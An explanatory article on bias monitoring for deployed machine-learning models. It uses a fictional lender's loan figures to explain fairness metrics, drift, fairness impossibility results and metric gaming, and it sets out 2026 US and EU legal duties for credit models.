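# Bias Monitoring and Compliance Checks for Deployed Machine-Learning Models

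## How a deployed model works and how bias in it is measured

A machine-learning model is a program that derives its rules from past cases instead of following rules written by a programmer. Banks use such models to decide who gets a loan, employers use them to sort job applications, and many companies now use language models to answer customers. Bias monitoring means measuring whether a model's results differ between groups of people, both before it goes into service and while it is in use. A compliance check compares those measurements, or other facts about the model, with what a law or the organisation's own policy requires. Organisations increasingly build both into the *deployment pipeline*, the automated sequence of steps that trains, tests, releases, runs and replaces a model. A yearly review would miss most versions of a model that changes every month.

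The running example is an invented lender that receives loan applications from 8,000 people in group A and 2,000 in group B each month. A and B are *protected groups*, meaning people who share a characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, on which law or policy forbids discrimination. The lender's model uses each application to estimate the probability that the applicant will repay, and it approves everyone above a cut-off.

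### From training data to replacement

The pipeline starts with past applications and their *outcome labels*, the later facts that show whether a prediction was right. For a loan, the label is whether the borrower repaid. At this step, a reviewer can count the group B cases in the data, look for missing fields, and check whether "repaid" meant the same thing for everyone. If the lender gave some customers extra weeks before recording a default, the labels favour those customers, and a model trained on these labels will too.

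Training fits the model to these cases. A check at this stage can compare candidate versions by group before one is chosen. This is also one of the stages at which engineers can repair bias they have found. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, sorts repairs by whether they come before, during or after training. Before training, engineers can reweight or alter the data, which works with almost any model but may destroy useful, legitimate patterns. During training, they can add a fairness penalty to the quantity being optimised, which usually gives the best balance between accuracy and fairness but ties the method to one type of model. After training, they can adjust cut-offs, which needs no retraining and so suits a system bought from a supplier, but makes the output somewhat worse.

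Testing runs the finished model on applications that were not in its training data, and is the natural stage to compute the group measures defined below. The organisation then registers the model version by storing it under a number, with a record of the data, code and test results behind it. A useful clerical check at this point is whether every mandatory test has a result and a named person signed off.

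The next step is release. A *release gate* is a pipeline step that blocks a model version unless it meets stated conditions. The lender's gate blocks any version whose gap in approval rates exceeds 10 percentage points. Many organisations release in stages. A new version first scores live applications without deciding them, or decides only a small share, and the organisation can check each group separately at every stage.

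Once the model makes live decisions, monitoring replaces testing. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, explains that testing typically happens at discrete points before deployment, in controlled scenarios, while monitoring runs continuously on live data. Commercial tools already do part of this work. In one such product, documented in Databricks' *Monitor fairness and bias for classification models*, a user defines a group with a simple expression such as "age < 25". The software then compares that group with everyone else on four measures, and the model's owner can set it to alert an on-call person when one of them passes a threshold.

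In the last stage, replacement, engineers train a new version on more recent cases and put it through the same steps. This stage adds a comparison of the new and old versions for each group, because an update can improve results on average and still make them worse for the smaller group. A sensible lender also keeps the old version ready in case it has to withdraw the new one.

### The lender's figures and the measures

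The lender's month looks like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Would repay | 5,600 | 1,200 |
| Would repay, and approved | 4,480 | 900 |
| Would default | 2,400 | 800 |
| Would default, and approved | 320 | 120 |
| Approved in all | 4,800 | 1,020 |

The example assumes that someone knows how every applicant would have behaved, which no real lender does. A lender learns how the people it approved behaved only months or years later, and it usually learns nothing about those it refused.

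Four measures describe how the model treats each group. Here, a "positive" is a decision to approve an applicant, and a "true positive" is a decision to approve an applicant who repays.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | approved ÷ applicants | 4,800 ÷ 8,000 = 60% | 1,020 ÷ 2,000 = 51% |
| True positive rate | approved repayers ÷ all repayers | 4,480 ÷ 5,600 = 80% | 900 ÷ 1,200 = 75% |
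| False positive rate | approved defaulters ÷ all defaulters | 320 ÷ 2,400 = 13.3% | 120 ÷ 800 = 15% |
| Precision | approved repayers ÷ all approved | 4,480 ÷ 4,800 = 93.3% | 900 ÷ 1,020 = 88.2% |

The *selection rate* is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. The *demographic parity difference* is the gap between the groups' selection rates. For the lender, this is the approval gap, 60 − 51 = 9 percentage points, which is just within the limit of 10. The *disparate impact ratio* is the lower rate divided by the higher one, here 51 ÷ 60 = 0.85. Neither measure accounts for who would have repaid.

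The *equalized odds difference* is the larger of the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates between groups. Here the first gap is 5 points and the second is about 1.7, so the equalized odds difference is 5 points. An applicant who would have repaid has a 25% chance of refusal in group B, compared with 20% in group A.

Precision is the share of approved loans that are repaid. In the same month, about 12% of the loans made to group B go bad, compared with less than 7% in group A. The month's figures therefore support both the complaint that the model is too strict with group B's good payers and the complaint that it is too lenient with group B as a whole. When repayment rates differ between groups (70% and 60% here), a model generally cannot satisfy every measure at once.

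*Calibration* is the agreement between a model's predicted probabilities and the rates at which outcomes occur. If a model is calibrated, about 80% of the applicants to whom it gives an 80% chance of repaying will repay. It is calibrated by group when this agreement holds within A and within B separately. If only 70% of the group B applicants with that score repaid, the score would overstate their chance of repaying, and a cut-off at 80% would mean something different for each group. Testing calibration requires the scores themselves, because the lender's table of approvals and refusals doesn't distinguish applicants who barely passed the cut-off from those who were nearly certain to repay.

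Anyone comparing two reports on the same model should check which outcome each counts as "positive". In Databricks' example of a model that predicts default, a false positive is a good payer whom the model flags as a bad one, the reverse of the meaning in the table above. The names of the metrics also vary. Databricks calls a comparison of selection rates "statistical parity", of false positive rates "predictive equality", and of precision "predictive parity".

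The measures also become available at different times. The lender can compute selection rates the same day, but it can compute precision only after the loans have had time to default. True and false positive rates depend on whether refused applicants would have repaid, which the lender can't observe, so in practice it has to estimate these rates.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for a selection ratio is the American four-fifths rule, which comes from 1978 guidelines on hiring and promotion. The EEOC (2024), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, gives the test in the codified text: federal enforcement agencies compare the selection rate of each race, sex or ethnic group with that of the most-selected group, and generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of "adverse impact". They will generally not regard a ratio above four-fifths as such evidence.

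At 0.85, the lender passes the four-fifths rule, but the guidelines cover employment, so passing gives a lender no legal protection. Even for employers, the rule has limited legal force. Under Title VII, the main US statute on workplace discrimination, the EEOC can make binding rules only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting, as it acknowledges in its *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* (2026). The four-fifths rule may also be rescinded. The agency's regulatory agenda projected a final rule rescinding the interpretive parts of the guidelines for November 2026, effective January 2027, though according to the National Law Review the agency does not intend this to change how other agencies apply them. The proposed rescission has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

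The larger problem is statistical, and the EEOC guidelines partly address it. Under them, a smaller difference may still amount to adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers. The lender's 9-point gap, based on 10,000 applicants, is about seven times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), so chance does not explain it, whatever the ratio. Results from a single branch in a single week are much less certain. If the branch has 40 applicants from group A and 10 from group B, and approves 24 and 4 of them respectively, the ratio is 0.67 and the branch fails. One more approval in group B would raise the ratio to 0.83, and the branch would pass. Ferrara criticises fixed thresholds because a rule that compares one estimate with one number produces false alarms in small groups and misses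 real disparities in large ones.

The ratio also depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. A model that approved 99% of group A and 80% of group B would pass at 0.81, although it refused people in group B twenty times as often. The ratio does not measure mistakes either. The lender could reach a perfect 1.0 by approving 180 of the 980 refused applicants in group B at random. On average, only about 55 of them would be among the 300 good payers the model now refuses, and the other 125 or so would end up with debts they cannot keep up with.

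### Three things that can change after release

All these figures describe one month. *Drift* is a change over time in a model's inputs, in its outputs, or in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Leest and colleagues express the main kinds of drift as changes in probability distributions, where X is the information on the application and Y is the outcome.

In *feature drift*, P(X) changes because different people apply. For example, if the lender starts to advertise at universities, the typical applicant becomes younger and has a shorter payment history. This can be harmless if a short history still implies the same risk of missed payments. In *concept drift*, P(Y | X) changes, so the same application now implies a different outcome. For example, after interest rates rise, households with the same income and debts as last year's applicants start to miss payments. Concept drift usually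 does damage and is hard to detect because the applications may look normal. Some apparent drift comes from changes in the data format rather than in the applicants. If a data supplier switches from annual to monthly income without notice, every applicant's recorded income drops sharply.

*Fairness drift* is a change over time in the gap between groups on a chosen measure. Either of the other two can cause it but can also occur without it. An earlier clinical paper, *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, defined it more narrowly, as "differential performance drift across subpopulations". That definition fits error rates and calibration better than approval gaps, which can change while the model's performance stays the same.

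A formula from Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, makes this plain. Write r for the share of a group that would repay. Then:

selection rate = r × true positive rate + (1 − r) × false positive rate

For group B that gives 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.51, as in the table. Suppose a large employer of group B workers closes, and the share of group B applicants who would repay falls from 60% to 55%. Suppose also that applicants who would repay and those who would not each look the same on paper as before, so both error rates stay the same. The selection rate for group B becomes 0.55 × 0.75 + 0.45 × 0.15 = 0.48. The approval gap is now 12 points, over the lender's limit, although the model has not changed. Precision in group B has fallen from 88.2% to 85.9%, while the equalized odds difference is still 5 points. A fall of under two points in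 group B's repayment rate would have been enough to bring the approval gap to the lender's limit.

Asiaee and Aryan prove that, under their assumption, if a model that predicts better than chance approves two groups at equal rates and the groups' repayment rates then change, the approval rates become unequal unless the two changes offset each other in one exact proportion. The assumption is strong, since a recession that makes more people default may well also change what their applications look like. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) shows, using property-tax valuations, that fairness can improve or worsen even when the algorithm does not change.

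The lender would have had no warning from overall accuracy, which is the share of all decisions that turn out right, whether approvals of applicants who repay or refusals of those who would default. In the original month, the model decides correctly for 6,560 of 8,000 applicants in group A (82%) and 1,580 of 2,000 in group B (79%), so overall accuracy is 81.4%. After the employer closes, it rises slightly to 81.5%.

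Overall accuracy can also stay the same while the model gets much worse for one group, because it is an average in which group A has four times the weight of group B. If the model had approved 100 more of group A's good payers and 100 fewer of group B's in the original month, it would still have made 5,820 approvals and 8,140 correct decisions, so accuracy would have stayed at 81.4%. But the true positive rate would have been 81.8% in group A and 66.7% in group B, a gap of 15 points, up from 5, and the approval gap would also have grown to 15 points. Drawing on their work on surgical risk models, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) warn in *Emerging algorithmic bias* that monitoring only overall performance may miss fairness drift. The lender can find the change only by splitting its figures by group, which requires knowing or estimating each applicant's group.

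## Turning stated values into requirements that can be tested

The lender's decisions to limit the gap in approval rates rather than the gap in precision, and to set the limit at 10 points, rest on a view of what it owes its customers. That view can't be calculated from its figures. In the mathematical paper *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) say in *The Gold in Bias* that even the word "biased" has meaning only relative to a goal or reference that somebody has chosen.

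*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) borrows a distinction from the social sciences between a *construct*, an idea that nobody can observe directly, and its *operationalisation*, a set of assumptions that leads from the idea to a number. Fairness is a construct, and a measure such as the approval gap is an operationalisation of it. People who forget the assumptions start to treat the measure as fairness itself.

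### Five steps from a promise to a test

Suppose the lender's website promises, "We treat every customer fairly." No test could show that the lender had broken this promise. Written requirements are often just as hard to test. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) quotes a requirement that a loan system "must ensure that applicants are treated fairly regardless of their financial background". A developer can't tell from this what to measure, and taken literally, it would stop the lender from looking at income.

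The lender can get from its promise to a requirement in five steps:

1. Name the harm feared. Staff worry that the model shuts people in group B out of ordinary credit, so that they take dearer loans or go without.
2. Name the people affected. These are group B's applicants, and perhaps also people who never apply because the lender refused their friends.
3. Find an observable sign. If the worry is justified, applicants from group B will get loans less often than applicants from group A.
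4. Choose a measure and a limit. The lender takes the approval gap over each calendar month and allows at most 10 percentage points.
5. Name the person who answers for it. The head of lending does, because that person can withdraw the model.

People who never apply are included at step 2 but missing by step 4, because no application records them. The lender should note such omissions next to the requirement so that the next team doesn't assume the measure covers everyone.

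A colleague who handles complaints could start from the same promise but fear a different harm, that the model refuses someone because of their group. This harm could affect individual applicants in either group, and its sign is a decision that would change if only the applicant's group changed. To test for it, the lender takes 1,000 real applications, switches the recorded group, scores them again and allows at most one decision to change. The head of data science is responsible for the result. Researchers call the underlying property *counterfactual fairness*.

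Both translations are defensible, but a model can pass one test and fail the other. A model that never sees the applicant's group passes the switching test but can still have a 9-point approval gap. If the lender lowered the cut-off for group B to close the gap, applicants who scored between the two cut-offs would get different decisions depending on their group, and the model would fail the switching test. (Whether the law permits different cut-offs is a separate question.) *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (2026) warns of "interpretation bias" when people turn ethical or legal norms into technical constraints. This is an example, because whoever chooses the translation determines which model passes.

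The switching test can also miss bias when features such as postcode or employer track group membership, because switching only the group changes very little. A stricter version would also change the features that follow from a person's group, but someone would have to decide which features those are.

### Why the lender cannot equalise everything

Agreeing on values would not settle which measure to equalise. Suppose everyone at the lender wants the model to "work equally well for both groups", and engineers improve it until both groups have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 13.3%. Because 70% of group A and 60% of group B would repay, the approval rates still differ (60% for A and 53.3% for B), as does precision (93.3% for A and 90% for B). The table shows what happens to group B if the lender keeps that group's true positive rate at 80% and equalises one other measure.

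| | Approval rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A throughout | 60% | 80% | 13.3% | 93.3% |
| Group B, equal false positive rate | 53.3% | 80% | 13.3% | 90% |
| Group B, equal precision | 51.4% | 80% | 8.6% | 93.3% |
| Group B, equal approval rate | 60% | 80% | 30% | 80% |

In the bottom row, one in five of the loans to group B goes bad, compared with one in fifteen for group A.

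Chouldechova's formula explains the pattern. With r again standing for the share of a group that would repay:

false positive rate = r/(1 − r) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

The first factor is 2.33 for group A and 1.5 for group B, so if precision and the true positive rate are the same in both groups, the false positive rates must differ. Whenever the groups' underlying rates differ, a model cannot have equal precision, equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The only exceptions are a model with 100% precision, which never approves a defaulter, and a useless model that approves no good payers.

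Chouldechova derived this to clarify a dispute about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Reporters at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that defendants with high-risk scores reoffended at the same rate in both groups. Both findings could be true because the recorded reoffending rates differed overall, at 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones. Given that difference, if Northpointe's finding held, some imbalance in the errors was unavoidable.

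*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result about the scores themselves, before anyone applies a cut-off. The first of its three conditions is calibration within each group. The second, balance for the positive class, means that people who would repay get the same average score in both groups. The third, balance for the negative class, means the same for people who would default. All three can hold together only if the model predicts perfectly or both groups repay at the same rate.

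The lender's numbers show why. Let y be the average score of people who would repay and x the average score of people who would default, the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its repayment rate, so:

0.7y + 0.3x = 0.7

0.6y + 0.4x = 0.6

The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which means predicting every applicant's outcome with certainty. If the repayment rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and would have other solutions. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so replacing the model with a human loan officer would not avoid the problem. It also holds approximately, in that a model can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the repayment rates are nearly equal.

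These results rule out exact equality, but a requirement allows a gap up to a limit. The table's second row has an approval gap of 6.7 points and a precision gap of 3.3, which would satisfy limits of 10 and 5 points respectively. If the limits were tight enough, or repayment rates far enough apart, no usable model would meet every limit. The lender should check for this before writing several limits into a release gate, or the gate may block every usable version. The theorems also don't establish which definition to choose, and Kleinberg and colleagues expressly decline to recommend how to settle a conflict between definitions.

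### Whether the measure captures the value

Jacobs and Wallach offer a way to examine a measure before relying on it. They start with reliability, which is whether a second measurement gives the same answer when nothing has changed. Their examples include a New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next. An example more relevant to a lender is the UK's Universal Credit benefit, which added up wages over a rolling month. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit. A lender that infers income from bank deposits can make the same mistake, mostly with people whose paydays vary.

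They then list seven aspects of validity, which is a matter of degree. The approval gap does well on *face validity*, since its values look plausible. It does poorly on *content validity*, which is how fully a measure covers the idea, because it leaves out the price and size of the loan and who would have repaid. *Convergent validity* is whether the gap agrees with other good evidence, such as a careful review of refused cases. For *discriminant validity*, the lender would check whether the gap mostly reflects something else, such as group B's applicants being younger. *Predictive validity* and *hypothesis validity* concern usefulness. A wide gap should go with more borrowing from expensive lenders, and it should fit what researchers already know about access to credit. *Consequential validity* concerns what happens to people once the lender acts on the number.

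Biased outcome labels are the most common reason a reasonable measure fails. COMPAS counts a new arrest as reoffending, so it misses crimes that lead to no arrest and includes false arrests. Jacobs and Wallach also describe a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of software that chose US patients for extra care. The software used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for their need. Black patients had less access to care, so their care had cost less than that of white patients with similar needs, and they made up only 18% of the patients the software selected.

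The lender could have the same problem without seeing it. Suppose 200 of the 800 recorded defaulters in group B paid within the extra weeks that the lender routinely allows group A, and the model approved 15% of them, as it did other recorded defaulters. Group B then has 1,400 good payers, of whom the model approved 930. Correcting the records lowers group B's true positive rate from 75% to 66% and widens the gap with group A from 5 points to nearly 14. Any measure that relies on repayment has the same error. The best argument for keeping the approval gap is that it does not use outcome labels.

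Some harms do not appear in any group average. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) distinguish fair outcomes from *procedural fairness* (how a decision is made) and *interactional fairness* (whether people understand what the system tells them and feel respected). They note that interactional fairness is hard to measure. A lender could approve every group at the same rate and still send every refused applicant a letter that gives no usable reason and no way to reach a person.

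Equal approval rates can also hide differences in how a model treats groups. Ferrara describes models that lower a group's scores for one feature and raise them for another, so that the two effects cancel out in the approval rate. The proposed check trains a second model to predict an applicant's group only from how much each item on the application moved the score. A better-than-chance result counts as unequal treatment. This standard is demanding for a lender because if incomes differ between the groups, income will move their scores differently, and that alone may let the second model predict the group.

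### What happens when a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models this as M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. If discrepancies follow a normal distribution, very large ones are extremely rare and pursuing M does little damage. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the highest values of M come with lower values of G, so maximising M harms the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that the effect depends greatly on how the discrepancy and the goal are related, and suggests that combining several measures may help.

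For the lender, the discrepancy is anything that narrows the approval gap without getting anyone a loan. Suppose the lender adds an "eligibility checker" to its website, and the checker turns away 200 of the 980 people in group B whom the model would have refused. Those 200 no longer count as applicants, so group B's approval rate rises to 1,020 out of 1,800, or 56.7%. The gap falls from 9 points to 3.3, although the lender has made no extra loans. It can prevent this by counting everyone who starts an application, including those the checker turns away.

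The lender could also close the gap in true positive rates by refusing 280 more of group A's good payers, which would lower that group's rate to 75%. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) argues that a sound fairness metric should not encourage knowingly wrong predictions like these. It also should not discourage data collection, as a metric does if it looks worse merely because someone has gathered more cases from a group.

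*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes two defences: gating a system on several dimensions, so that a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another, and tying every score to evidence. A separate minimum for group A's true positive rate would catch the shortcut above. Keeping metrics secret also makes them harder to game, but *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) points out that outsiders can hardly analyse a system for bias without knowing its metrics.

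### What people choose when researchers ask them

Demographic parity, the lender's approval gap, is among the measures that specialists use most. People whom a model's decisions might affect seem to favour it much less. In *I think this is fair*, Luo and colleagues gave 30 people without AI training a credit-scoring model built on 1,000 German loan records. In sessions of nearly two hours, each person chose which characteristics to protect, how to measure fairness for each, and what limit to set. The analysis covers the 26 who judged the model by its outcomes. Across 128 pairings of a characteristic with a measure, they never chose demographic parity. They chose counterfactual fairness 31 times, a definition of their own 28 times and equal true positive rates 20 times. Their limits were mostly stricter than the usual 10% or 20%, averaging 6% for counterfactual fairness by age. They also worried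 about characteristics that no discrimination law covers, such as whether an applicant had given a telephone number.

*EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by largely the same team, had similar results. None of its 18 participants ranked demographic parity first, though two ranked it third. Seven ranked first a version that compares approval rates only among people who are similar in characteristics such as job or savings. Their average limit for gaps between groups was 9.28%, close to the lender's. The participants then negotiated in teams, and one team reached a sensible compromise to use the like-for-like comparison for everyone and apply the counterfactual test when somebody complains. Both samples are small, and the later study's was mostly young people recruited locally, so the preferences are more useful as a warning about default fairness measures than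 as an estimate of public opinion.

Larger studies found more disagreement. In *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, Yokota and Nakao (2025) had 837 US crowdworkers each choose 20 times between two hypothetical job-matching models. They sorted the participants into five clusters by the weight each gave to seven measures of accuracy and fairness. The sample was 89% White and two-thirds male, so it is a poor guide to what a minority group wants.

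In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, one on hiring and one on bail, with a total of 1,193 people. Participants across political and racial lines approved of algorithms that treated people alike regardless of group, but they disagreed about algorithms that favoured historically marginalised groups. In the hiring experiment, liberals rated these as highly as group-blind ones, while conservatives rated them as badly as openly discriminatory ones. In the bail experiment, racial minorities and the dominant racial group disagreed about them. Telling participants that the system was unjust did not change their views.

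Judgements also depend on why people think a gap exists. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people, most of them with some technical training, to rate versions of a cancer-prediction model for two races. Participants preferred equal accuracy when models trained on each race separately did equally well, or when they weren't told how those models did. When the separate models differed by 10 points, participants tended to prefer the version that kept the difference, even over one that brought the worse-served race up to the other's level without reducing accuracy for the other. The researchers suspect that participants anchored on the figures they saw first. The sample was also heavily filtered, from 380 people who began the survey.

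Practitioners often struggle to settle on any measure. Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners in 23 countries, who at first tended to confuse fairness with accuracy. Accuracy is a bad stand-in, as the lender's unchanged 81.4% showed. Participants also reported unclear definitions of fairness and limited support for measuring it, and their ways of checking it were inconsistent. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (2025), which examined practitioners' own writing, found 18 passages that defined fairness by context and ethics and 8 that defined it by statistical criteria.

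### Who should choose the measure

Product owners have a good claim to set the limit, because they know what the system can do and can change it, but they also have the most to gain from a lenient one. Boufaied and colleagues found that fairness often received lower priority than model performance, deadlines and missing features.

Lawyers know what the lender must not do, and they can keep its products consistent. But legal duties set only a minimum, and they seldom settle which of several lawful measures best fits a promise. Regulators can bind every lender, so careful lenders do not lose business to careless ones, and their measures make lenders comparable. The drawbacks are that a single number is applied to very different products, and that all lenders have a published target to aim at.

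The people a system affects bear its errors and notice things that insiders miss. Jacobs and Wallach argue that choosing between measures is a debate about values, and that mathematics hides this debate from the people the system is most likely to affect. It's common to ask someone else on their behalf. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes an earlier study in which researchers interviewed 23 employees of the micro-lending platform Kiva about the priority given to lenders, borrowers and partners, without involving those groups directly. The objection to asking affected people is that they disagree, as the surveys show, and that a majority vote at this lender would give group A the decision.

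The most workable approach is to divide the decision. Affected people, including some whom the lender has refused, should have the main say in which harms go on the list, because experts have the least advantage there. Lawyers and regulators set the minimum requirements. Specialists then propose measures and explain what each leaves out, and a senior manager outside the product team sets the limits that the product owner has to meet.

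All this may take months, and a crude measure is usually better than an untested promise. The approval gap is available at once, and a jump from 9 points to 15 would call for an explanation on almost any view of fairness. But if passing the test earns the model the label "fair", people may then adopt it without looking further, as Jacobs and Wallach warn. The lender can start with the crude measure, provided it treats a pass as the absence of one warning sign.

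### The lender's requirements

| Promise in plain words | Harm, and people affected | Observable sign | Measure and limit | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in group B can get ordinary credit | Group B applicants end up with dearer loans or none | Group B gets loans less often | Monthly approval gap among all who start an application: at most 10 points | Head of lending |
| Reliable payers have the same chance | Good payers whom the model refuses, above all in group B | More refusals among group B's good payers | Estimated gap in true positive rates: at most 5 points, with group A's rate at 78% or more | Head of credit risk |
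| We do not lend people into trouble | Borrowers in either group who can't keep up with payments | Approved loans go bad | Defaults among approved loans: at most 12% in each group | Chief risk officer |
| Who you are does not change the answer | Any applicant | The decision changes with the recorded group | Switching test on 1,000 applications: at most one change | Head of data science |
| If we refuse you, you get respect, a reason and a second look | Refused applicants who feel humiliated or can't correct a mistake | Letters that people can't understand, appeals that nobody reads | No metric. Each month two reviewers from outside the lending team read 40 refusal letters, half from each group, and every appeal. Either can order a new letter or reopen a case | Head of complaints |

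*Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (2025) proposes compiling structured templates like this one into machine-readable rules and running the resulting tests automatically in the pipeline. This would suit the four numerical rows. For the last row, software can check only that the review took place and that two named people signed it.

Three of the limits are suspicious because they sit at or just above the current model's results, which are an approval gap of 9 points, a true positive gap of 5 points and a default rate of 11.8% in group B. The ten-point limit is at least a common convention. For the other two, the lender should record who proposed the limit, on what grounds, and whether that person had already seen the model's results.

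## Finding the legal duties and building them into the pipeline

A legislature or regulator can change the lender's duties while the model and the code that checks it stay the same, as happened several times in 2026. A check written for an old rule still returns a pass or fail at every release, and the result doesn't show that the rule no longer applies.

Suppose the lender is a bank with customers in the United States and the European Union. Someone at the bank has to find the legal duties that apply, confirm that each is still in force, and work out how to test compliance with it.

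### American guidance on bank models

From 2011, American banks built their model controls around guidance known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, three bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the regulators promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. In a footnote, they keep the power to act when poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

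The guidance covers the lender's credit model but not a language-model assistant that answers customers, because the regulators left out generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Each bank has to decide for itself how to control such systems. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, adds that the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future".

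SR 26-2 has little to do with bias, and a bank could probably follow all of it without ever comparing a model's results across groups. It defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", so a model that refuses good payers in group B counts as a risk only if the bank loses money, for example through lost interest or a lawsuit. In the same bulletin, the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, which had an appendix on compliance.

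Its most useful idea for bias testing is *effective challenge*, which is critical analysis by objective experts who assess a model's risks and have it changed where necessary, from development through to monitoring. Besides expertise, they need enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. A junior analyst who finds a flaw in the approval-gap test but can't delay a release does not provide effective challenge. The regulators also judge a validation by its rigour, so having a separate validation department does not in itself prove that the validation is adequate.

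### What remains of disparate impact in lending

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending. It covers *disparate treatment*, which means treating applicants worse because of a protected characteristic. Since 21 July 2026 it has no longer covered *disparate impact*, which means using a neutral-looking practice that harms one group more than others without a good enough business reason, whether or not anyone intended it.

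The approval gap measures impact, so passing that test now has almost no bearing on compliance with Regulation B. Disparate treatment remains illegal, including choosing a neutral-looking feature, such as postcode, to screen out a group. Setting a lower cut-off for group B would generally also count as disparate treatment if the groups differ by race or sex. Lenders must still give refused applicants specific reasons.

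Other laws still allow disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, allows them. States also have their own statutes, and in July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest after alleging, among other things, that the company had not tested its automated underwriting for disparate impact. Claims about older decisions may also still reach court, because the federal statute allows five years to sue. The lender should therefore keep both the test and its old results, but record fair housing law, state law and its own policy as the reasons for the test.

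Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination and to assess the impact of high-risk systems. In 2026 the state replaced the Act with a disclosure law that takes effect in January 2027. Compliance with a disclosure law depends on the information a lender gives customers, so a lender with an approval gap of 30 points could still comply. New York City's better-known bias-audit law covers only hiring and promotion.

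### The European duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The legislators said they delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were late.

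A system put on the market before the new date is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. A lender that retrains every month therefore needs to determine whether retraining counts as a significant change. Refitting the same model to newer cases arguably does not change the design, but adding a new data source arguably does. The transitional rule does not mention retraining, so the lender should record what changed in each version and who decided whether the change was significant.

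Article 10 of the Act requires providers to examine the data used to train and test a system for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause discrimination that EU law forbids. They must then take appropriate measures against those biases. The 2026 regulation widens the legal basis for using sensitive data in this work, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment does not itself oblige anyone to look for bias.

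Articles 12, 19 and 26 require the system to record events automatically throughout its life, and require both its provider and the company using it to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A lender that builds and uses its own model is both provider and user. Six months is too short for such a lender, because if it deletes a log in month seven, it can't trace the decision behind a loan that fails in month ten. A draft standard for logging, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), reached the enquiry stage in May.

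Article 72 requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release. They must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, and use the data to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The article is outside the postponed chapter, but the rule that classifies systems as high-risk has been postponed. The Commission can no longer impose a template for the plan. Instead, it must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin.

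None of these articles sets a numerical limit for bias. The Act leaves such detail to standards, and a company that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the duties that standard covers. The standard for bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. The Commission requested it to support the data duties, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, reports that the draft opened for public comment in October, the same month the first AI Act standard, on quality management, was listed in the Official Journal.

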